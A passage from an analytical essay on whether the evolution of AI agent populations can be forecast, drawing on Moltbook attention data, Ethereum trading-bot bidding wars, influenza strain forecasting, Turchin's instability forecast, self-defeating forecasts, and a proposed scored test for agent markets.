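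Whether Moltbook was stratified depends on whether the same agents kept the most attention over time. *Let There Be Claws* finds that accounts that arrived early collected a disproportionate share of attention. Part of this advantage is unavoidable when attention is counted as a running total. After 12 days, an account that receives ten upvotes a day will have 120, while an equally popular account that joined on day 11 will have 20. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* looked at the network day by day and found no agents that remained dominant. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that attention was very unequal but agents rarely kept a high rank for long, at least in the first two weeks.

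People may be partly responsible for the concentration. Owners can choose an agent's model, write its instructions and tell it what to post, and one person can run many accounts. *Let There Be Claws* found recurring templates and signs of automated posting, which could come from agents that behave alike or from owners who gave them similar instructions. Counts of posts and upvotes cannot distinguish between these explanations, so they do not show how much of the activity people directed.

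*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Moltbook with Reddit, a similar platform for people. At low and moderate levels of activity, agents commented in fewer communities than Reddit users did, but the difference shrank among the most active users. The sizes of the platforms do not explain the gap. Narrow instructions from owners might explain it, and if so, the gap could disappear if people set up their agents differently.

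### Bidding wars between trading bots

Trading bots have competed for years, and their escalation is unusually well recorded. Many operate on Ethereum, a public ledger. When a token is cheaper on one exchange than on another, a bot can buy and sell it in a single transaction and keep the difference. Only the first bot succeeds, and the one that offers the highest fee usually goes first. For *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues recorded the resulting bidding wars for nine months.

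In one case from November 2018, a trader offered to buy tokens at ten times the market price, apparently because of a typing error. This created an opportunity worth 0.79 ether, or about $267. Two bots started bidding at around 25 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of computation. Within 13.8 seconds they made 85 bids and reached 8,856 gwei, doubling the price every 1.6 seconds on average. The block included the bids from about five seconds in, so the winner paid only 134 gwei per unit, or about $5 in total. For the amount of computation the winner used, the final bid would have cost 1.0 ether, more than the opportunity was worth.

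Neither bot bid its maximum immediately, because the time until the next block was random and an early block would let the leader win with a low bid. The most common Ethereum software required each bot to raise its own previous bid by at least 12.5%, and the loser had to pay part of its last bid. About 48 raises of 12.5% would have used up the whole profit in this auction, compared with 11 raises of 70%. Daian and colleagues prove that, under realistic conditions, two bots can sustain a cooperative strategy. The bots take turns making the smallest allowed raise, and if one deviates, the other bids away all the profit.

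Over the period, bots reacted faster and made more raises per auction, while the size of the raises converged on small increments of 12.5% and 15%. Daian and colleagues interpret the small raises as a move towards cooperation. A simpler explanation, which requires no threat of retaliation, is that each bot was avoiding overpayment. It is also unclear whether the gains in speed amount to an arms race, since better software and connections might have made the bots faster even without faster rivals.

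The researchers also affected the market they were studying. In August 2017 they published an early warning about these bots, with an estimate of how much one could earn, and most of the bots that later led the market joined shortly afterwards. They then released a fee-reducing tool that bots soon needed to compete. A forecast extrapolated from the market before the warning would have missed the surge in competition that followed.

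Daian and colleagues estimated the revenue from the simplest kind of arbitrage at more than $6 million, which *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, calls a conservative lower bound. The open bidding wars later became less important as bots moved to private auctions. *Time to Bribe* (2023) describes one run by the company Flashbots, in which bots submit sealed bids and pay nothing if they lose. In Daian and colleagues' model, sealed bids end the visible escalation but make competition more expensive, because equally informed bots then bid almost the full value of the opportunity from the start.

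A rule change in July 2025 shows more directly how much escalation depends on the auction. Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, replaced each two-second auction with ten 0.2-second auctions. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) compared 3,032 trading bots with 8,053 similarly active addresses that rarely competed for priority. The bots' average fee fell by 0.187 gwei relative to this control group, a drop equal to 59% of the bots' earlier average.

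Anchuri and colleagues discuss a weakness in the comparison. The control group paid almost no priority fees, so it would not have revealed a general fall in fees of, say, 30%. But the bots' fees dropped at the time of the change, with no sign of a decline beforehand, and the market was about equally volatile before and after. The new rule therefore probably caused much of the fall, although exactly how much is less certain.

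Anchuri and colleagues also split each winning fee into a floor, which hardly depends on the auction's length, and a premium for competition, which is roughly proportional to the length when many bots compete. If this held for the average fee, making auctions ten times shorter would remove 90% of the premium, and a 59% fall in the fee would mean that the premium had been about two thirds of it. Halving the shorter length would then reduce the remaining fee by only about 8%. Their own model also projects diminishing returns below 0.2 seconds. In September 2026, voters on another network, Arbitrum One, approved a similar auction with rounds adjustable from 0.025 to 0.25 seconds, so forecasters may soon be able to test such predictions.

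### Concentration among trading bots

Trading records cover longer periods than Moltbook records, so they are better evidence of whether inequality lasts. In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) studied bots that trade between Ethereum and conventional cryptocurrency exchanges. They estimate that 19 major traders earned $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades between August 2023 and March 2025. Three of them took 73% of this revenue over the whole period and about 90% in early 2025, and several of the others left the market.

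Two of the three, Wintermute and SCP, together earned more than half the revenue throughout the period. The third, which Wu and colleagues call Kayle, was a minor trader until about June 2024. A forecaster in 2023 could have predicted from the existing concentration that a few traders would continue to dominate, and could have named two of them, but Kayle's rise would have been much harder to foresee.

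Profits were less concentrated than revenue. Traders pay part of their revenue to builders, the firms that assemble blocks, to get their trades included. After these payments, the top three traders made about 56% of the profits, according to published estimates. However, Wintermute and SCP belonged to the same businesses as two of the builders, and passed nearly 90% of their revenue to those builders when using their blocks. Much of that money therefore stayed with the same owners, so profits could be more concentrated among owners than among traders.

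Kayle sent most of its trades to the builder Titan, and Wu and colleagues argue that the two strengthened each other. Between June and September 2024, Kayle's trading share in Titan's blocks and Titan's share of all blocks had a correlation of 0.74. Part of this correlation is expected, because Titan includes more of Kayle's trades when it builds more blocks. Each quantity also predicted the other a day later, but that happens when two quantities rise together over several months, even if neither affects the other. Kayle also paid Titan about twice as much as it paid all other builders combined, which is better evidence and suggests a special relationship between the two firms.

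Such concentration can arise without evolution. In *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets*, Sarenche and Liu (2026) modelled 20 traders with fixed abilities in auctions where the winner takes everything. They measured concentration by the number of equally successful traders that would produce the same inequality. This number was 4.3 when abilities varied broadly and 1.04 when one trader found 98% of opportunities and had much lower costs than the rest. It was 3.8 with that same trader in an auction that shared rewards among the better bids. To forecast inequality, we may therefore need to know the auction rules and how much traders differ, but not how their strategies evolve.

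The builder market has also been concentrated, with changing leaders. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (2026) divides the market from September 2022 to August 2025 into four phases. It describes an early builder with a very fast network whose share fell below 5% in early 2023. The share of rsync, Wintermute's partner, had also fallen below 5% by September 2024. Sarenche and Liu put Titan's share at about half of all blocks in May 2026. These changes of leader are not enough to show a cycle.

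## Forecasts of evolving populations checked against outcomes

A model can closely match the history of a market or a virus and still forecast badly, because someone fitting past data can try many formulas and keep the one that fits best, whereas a forecaster has to choose before seeing the outcome.

Gell-Mann (2011), in *Regularities in Human Affairs*, describes a forecast that nobody made. From the year 425 to about 1975, world population roughly followed the formula N = b/(T − t), where t is the year, b is a constant and T is the year in which the formula gives an infinite population. If b is 200 billion and T is 2025, the formula gives 250 million people in 1225 and 2 billion in 1925. Growth had to slow down before T, so Gell-Mann argues that someone with population figures in 1300 could have foreseen a slowdown around 2000. But the figures would have had to be very accurate. If we fit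 the formula to the populations of 400 and 1300, T is 1914 when the figure for 1300 is 10% too high, and 2185 when it is 10% too low. People in 1300 would also have had no reason to prefer this formula to others.

Few studies have checked forecasts of evolving populations against what happened next. Besides Lenski's bacteria, the main examples are viruses. *Concepts and methods for predicting viral evolution* (2024) describes forecasts up to a year ahead for influenza and SARS-CoV-2. *Dengue genetic divergence generates within-serotype antigenic variation, but serotypes dominate evolutionary dynamics* compares its forecasts with two null models. One assumes all dengue viruses are equally fit, and the other allows the main types to differ in fitness but ignores differences in people's immunity to them.

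### Influenza a year ahead

The World Health Organization (WHO) chooses strains for influenza vaccines about 12 months before the peak of the target season, so it has to anticipate how the virus will evolve. The A/H3N2 subtype changes fastest. Forecasters usually group its strains into clades, each descended from a recent common ancestor.

In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model that forecasts which H3N2 clades will grow over the next year. It estimates each strain's fitness from the genetic sequence of hemagglutinin, the surface protein that antibodies mainly target. Mutations at epitopes, the sites where antibodies attach, can raise fitness because they help the virus escape people's immunity. The model treats mutations elsewhere in the protein as slightly harmful. If xᵢ is a strain's present share and fᵢ its fitness, its share a year later is

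xᵢ exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The replicator equation gives this result if fitness stays constant for the year. For example, a clade with a 30% share whose fitness is 1 higher than that of all other strains would grow to 54%.

*The effects of a deleterious mutation load* reports that, on past data, the model correctly predicted the direction of change for 93% of the clades that grew and 76% of those that declined. *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees* reports similar accuracy for a method that uses no knowledge of influenza. The method assumes that strains are fit if their part of the family tree has recently branched a lot.

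Hindsight may have contributed to the 2014 result. Huddleston, Barnes and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating genotypes and phenotypes improves long-term forecasts of seasonal influenza A/H3N2 evolution*, point out that the model's list of 49 epitope sites came from a survey of mutations that succeeded between 1968 and 2005. A forecast for the 1990s could therefore use information from later years. When Huddleston and colleagues fitted their own model with these sites, novelty at the sites predicted growth until 2009 but not afterwards.

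They then ran a stricter test, developing several models on data from 1990 to 2015 and applying them unchanged to the years from 2015 to 2019. The next table shows the average number of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) by which the forecast population differed from the real one a year later. No forecast can reach zero, because new mutations appear during the year.

| Basis of the forecast | Error, 1990–2015 | Error, 2015–2019 |
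|---|---|---|
| No change from the present | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Epitope sites and harmful mutations, as in the 2014 model | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Recent branching and harmful mutations | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Sites where mutations are known to have spread by 2015 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| Laboratory tests of escape from antibodies, and harmful mutations | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Best possible forecast using existing strains | 2.6 | 2.3 |

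The model that did best up to 2015 was one of the worst afterwards. It relied on recent growth, which was a poor guide to the future of the clade A2/re. That clade rose from under 15% to over 50% in the year to April 2018, fell to about 30% over the next six months, and was extinct by October 2019. Forecasting that the fastest-growing family of AI agents will keep growing relies on the same kind of assumption.

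The model with laboratory tests held up best, probably because researchers kept updating it with new measurements. It still closed only 19% of the gap between the no-change forecast and the best possible one. That figure may slightly overstate the model's skill, because Huddleston and colleagues chose it as the best after seeing the later results, although it had also beaten the no-change forecast in the earlier period.

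### Clades, strains and mutations

How much skill a forecast retains depends on what it predicts. Forecasts for clades had little skill left after a year. In the 2015–2019 test, the best model correctly predicted growth for 52% of growing clades and decline for 58% of declining ones, barely better than chance.

Choosing a single strain that will resemble next year's viruses is easier. The best model's choices were closer to the future population than the actual vaccine strains were, by an average of 2.3 amino acids. But choosing the strain most typical of the present population gave an improvement of 2.2, so nearly all of the model's success came from the virus changing only gradually. The comparison with the vaccine strains is also a little unfair to the WHO, which needs strains that grow well in chicken eggs.

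Forecasts of individual mutations do worst. Under neutral copying, a mutation carried by 30% of viruses has a 30% chance of eventually taking over. *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues, 2021) found that H3N2 mutations take over about as often as this rule predicts. Among 120 mutations that had risen from zero to about 30%, the average share then stayed flat, and after two months their earlier rise no longer helped predict their course. Mutations in the H1N1 virus that has circulated since 2009 took over somewhat more often than the rule predicts.

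There is nevertheless strong evidence that H3N2 evolves under selection. Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues suggest that a mutation's advantage may disappear quickly as competing variants catch up. A population of AI agents could likewise match the neutral model on one statistic while under strong selection, if rivals copy every improvement within weeks.

*Predicting the antigenic evolution of seasonal influenza viruses using phylogenetic convergence* uses mutations that keep arising independently in different lineages to predict the next major change in the virus. In the past, an average of 5.3 such mutations arose at key sites between one major change and the next, and the next change nearly always involved one of them, so each candidate had roughly a one in five chance. Since September 2024 the researchers have prepared shortlists of these mutations for WHO vaccine meetings. The mutations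 with the strongest signals on the first list were present in only 0.8% and 1.6% of recent viruses. The shortlists are a better test than the historical pattern because they were made before the outcomes.

Forecast error also grows with the horizon. In *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy*, Huddleston and Bedford (2025) forecast the shares of clades that started at 10% or more. The average error was 10 percentage points at three months, 15 at six, 19 at nine and 20 at twelve. Receiving sequences after one month instead of three barely changed the twelve-month error. Huddleston and Bedford used the branching model and tested it partly on data from the years they had trained it on, so errors on new data could be larger.

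Even six months can be too far ahead to forecast which influenza strains will dominate. *Near real-time data on the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza virus* reports that new subclades of both H3N2 and H1N1 became dominant within six months of the choice of strains for the 2026 Southern Hemisphere vaccine.

### Turchin's forecast for the 2010s

Forecasts about human societies are rarely specific enough to check. A partial exception is a 2010 forecast in *Nature* by Peter Turchin, who models the rise and fall of states. He predicted that political instability in the United States and western Europe would probably grow over the next decade, based on falling living standards, growing competition among elites and weakening state finances. In 2020 he and Andrey Korotayev compared the forecast with records of demonstrations and riots, and found that both had increased sharply in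 the countries they examined.

Turchin's forecast had a direction and a deadline, but it did not specify which events would count or how much they had to increase. A vague forecast is more likely to come true by luck, so its success is weaker evidence for the theory. Suppose the probability of growing instability was 80% if Turchin's theory is right and 50% if it is wrong. Someone who thought the theory had a 30% chance of being right should raise this to 41% after the forecast succeeds. If Turchin had instead predicted an outcome with a probability of 80% if the theory is right but only 10% if it is wrong, a success would justify raising it to 77%.

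Turchin's forecast is also a single case. The countries had all been through the 2008 financial crisis and its aftermath, so instability in several of them does not count as several independent successes. To build a track record, Turchin would need to make many such forecasts for different periods and places, including some of declining instability.

In 2026 Turchin disagreed with the evolutionary biologist Michael Rose about how predictable history is. In an essay on "mental arms races", Rose argued that human creativity defeats any detailed theory of how civilisations rise and fall, although he accepted some minor regularities. Turchin replied that unpredictability helps people only when they compete, as in judo, where a fighter who falls into a pattern gets thrown. Dancers, by contrast, have to be predictable to their partners. His impression, which he did not measure, is that at least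 90% of everyday dealings are more like dancing. The share could be much lower for AI agents that trade or commit fraud.

Turchin also argues that large groups are often more predictable than individuals. It is easy to forecast the number of suicides in the United States this year, but not who will commit suicide tomorrow. Groups are most predictable when their members act independently. If 10,000 agents each decide at random whether to buy, the share that buys typically differs from 50% by only half a percentage point. If they all run on the same model and any two agents' decisions have a correlation of 0.1, the share typically differs by 16 points, and adding more agents hardly reduces this difference.

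Turchin also thinks it implausible that anyone could predict societies very accurately far into the future, but he attributes the difficulty to chaos rather than creativity.

### When agents can read the forecast

People and AI agents, unlike a virus, can read a forecast and change their plans. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, as part of a broader argument against training AI systems as if the world would not react to them. Once a system is in use, people, institutions and other algorithms adapt to it. The more aggressively it exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason others have to change the behaviour that produced the pattern.

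Trivedi and colleagues argue that the system cannot simply predict these reactions too, because past data contain no examples of how others behave once the new system is in use at scale, and the possible combinations of behaviour are too numerous to model. Most importantly, others can react to the prediction itself. For example, a forecast that one candidate will win an election may bring out more of the other candidate's supporters.

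Announcing a forecast of crowding can make it wrong. Suppose 100 agents each choose whether to run a job in a cheap hour or at another time. A job in the cheap hour earns 100 − n, where n is the number of agents that choose it, and a job at any other time earns 40. If a forecaster announces that 30 agents will use the cheap hour and all the agents believe it, each expects to earn about 70 there, so all 100 choose it and earn nothing. If they believe a forecast of 80 instead, none of them choose it. Either forecast might have come true if the agents had not seen it.

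If the announcement is instead that 60 agents will use the cheap hour, agents that believe it expect to earn about 40 whatever they choose, so none gains by changing its plans. This forecast describes an equilibrium and can remain true after everyone has read it. If each agent independently chooses the cheap hour about 60% of the time, between 50 and 70 agents will use it on about 97% of days.

The weakness of this reply is that agents with nothing to gain from changing their plans also have no particular reason to choose the cheap hour exactly 60% of the time. Whether the forecast comes true depends on how they respond to the announced number F. If 100 − 2F/3 agents turn up, an announcement of 60 comes true, and some announcement will come true whenever turnout changes smoothly with F. But if all the agents run on the same model, and all turn up when F is below 60 and stay away otherwise,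 every announcement is wrong.

A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. If customers want to use the same agent as everyone else, a trusted forecaster can lead them to adopt an agent by predicting that it will win. The forecast's accuracy is then not evidence of skill.

Trivedi and colleagues describe how others adapt as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind", which allows forecasts about whole populations. If fraudsters read that screening agents will switch from checking photos to checking sales histories in March, they can prepare for the switch. The screeners may then change their plans, so the forecast date is unlikely to be right. A forecast that both sides will keep adapting is more likely to be right, because knowing it gives neither side a reason to stop.

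### A scored test for populations of AI agents

Research on AI agents has little comparable to the influenza forecasts. Hendrycks, Crawley and Tanaka, and *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* all lack a dated, scorable forecast about a population of AI agents.

Researchers could start with a small market like the one Pilgrim and colleagues built. Twenty owners each enter one agent. In every round, the market removes the least profitable agent and replaces it with a rewritten copy of one of the five most profitable. Each copy belongs to its parent's owner, so the number of surviving founding lineages equals the number of owners still in the market.

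The forecaster has to give the probability that at most two owners are left after 100 removals. This probability is 14% under neutral copying, and would be about 94% if selection eliminated lineages three times as fast, as it did under fines in the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues. So the outcome distinguishes fairly well between chance and selection.

The forecaster may study practice runs on one base model, the language model that both runs the agents and rewrites their prompts. After the forecaster submits the probabilities, the researchers do 40 new runs on the same model and eight runs on each of five models from other developers. The score is again the average squared error, so lower is better.

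The influenza results suggest adding a no-change baseline, which assumes that the new runs will turn out like the practice runs. Suppose at most two owners were left in 80% of practice runs. In the new runs, this happens in 32 of 40 on the familiar model but only 16 of 40 on the others:

| Forecast | Score on the familiar model | Score on the new models |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral copying: 14% | 0.60 | 0.31 |
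| No change from the practice runs: 80% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Forecaster: 80% on the familiar model, 50% on the new ones | 0.16 | 0.25 |

On the familiar model, the forecaster learned nothing beyond what the practice runs showed. On the new models, the no-change forecast does worse than the neutral one, and the forecaster beats both because it is less confident. A better forecaster would also predict which of the five models behave differently, perhaps by measuring how each one tends to rewrite prompts.

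The test of whether forecasts carry over to new models covers five models with eight runs each. Runs on the same model mostly reflect that model's behavior, so the test has closer to five independent cases than 40. A forecaster with no skill and an even chance of beating the neutral model in each case would beat it in all five about 3% of the time.

To keep the forecast from influencing the result, the forecaster can publish only a cryptographic fingerprint before the runs, a short code that hides the forecast but can later be used to prove that nobody has changed it. The researchers can measure the effect of publication by repeating the 40 runs on the familiar model with the forecast in every agent's prompt. The agents would need some way to respond to it, such as choosing which problems to take on. If at most two owners were left in 20 of these runs instead of 32, publication would probably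 be the reason, since chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time.
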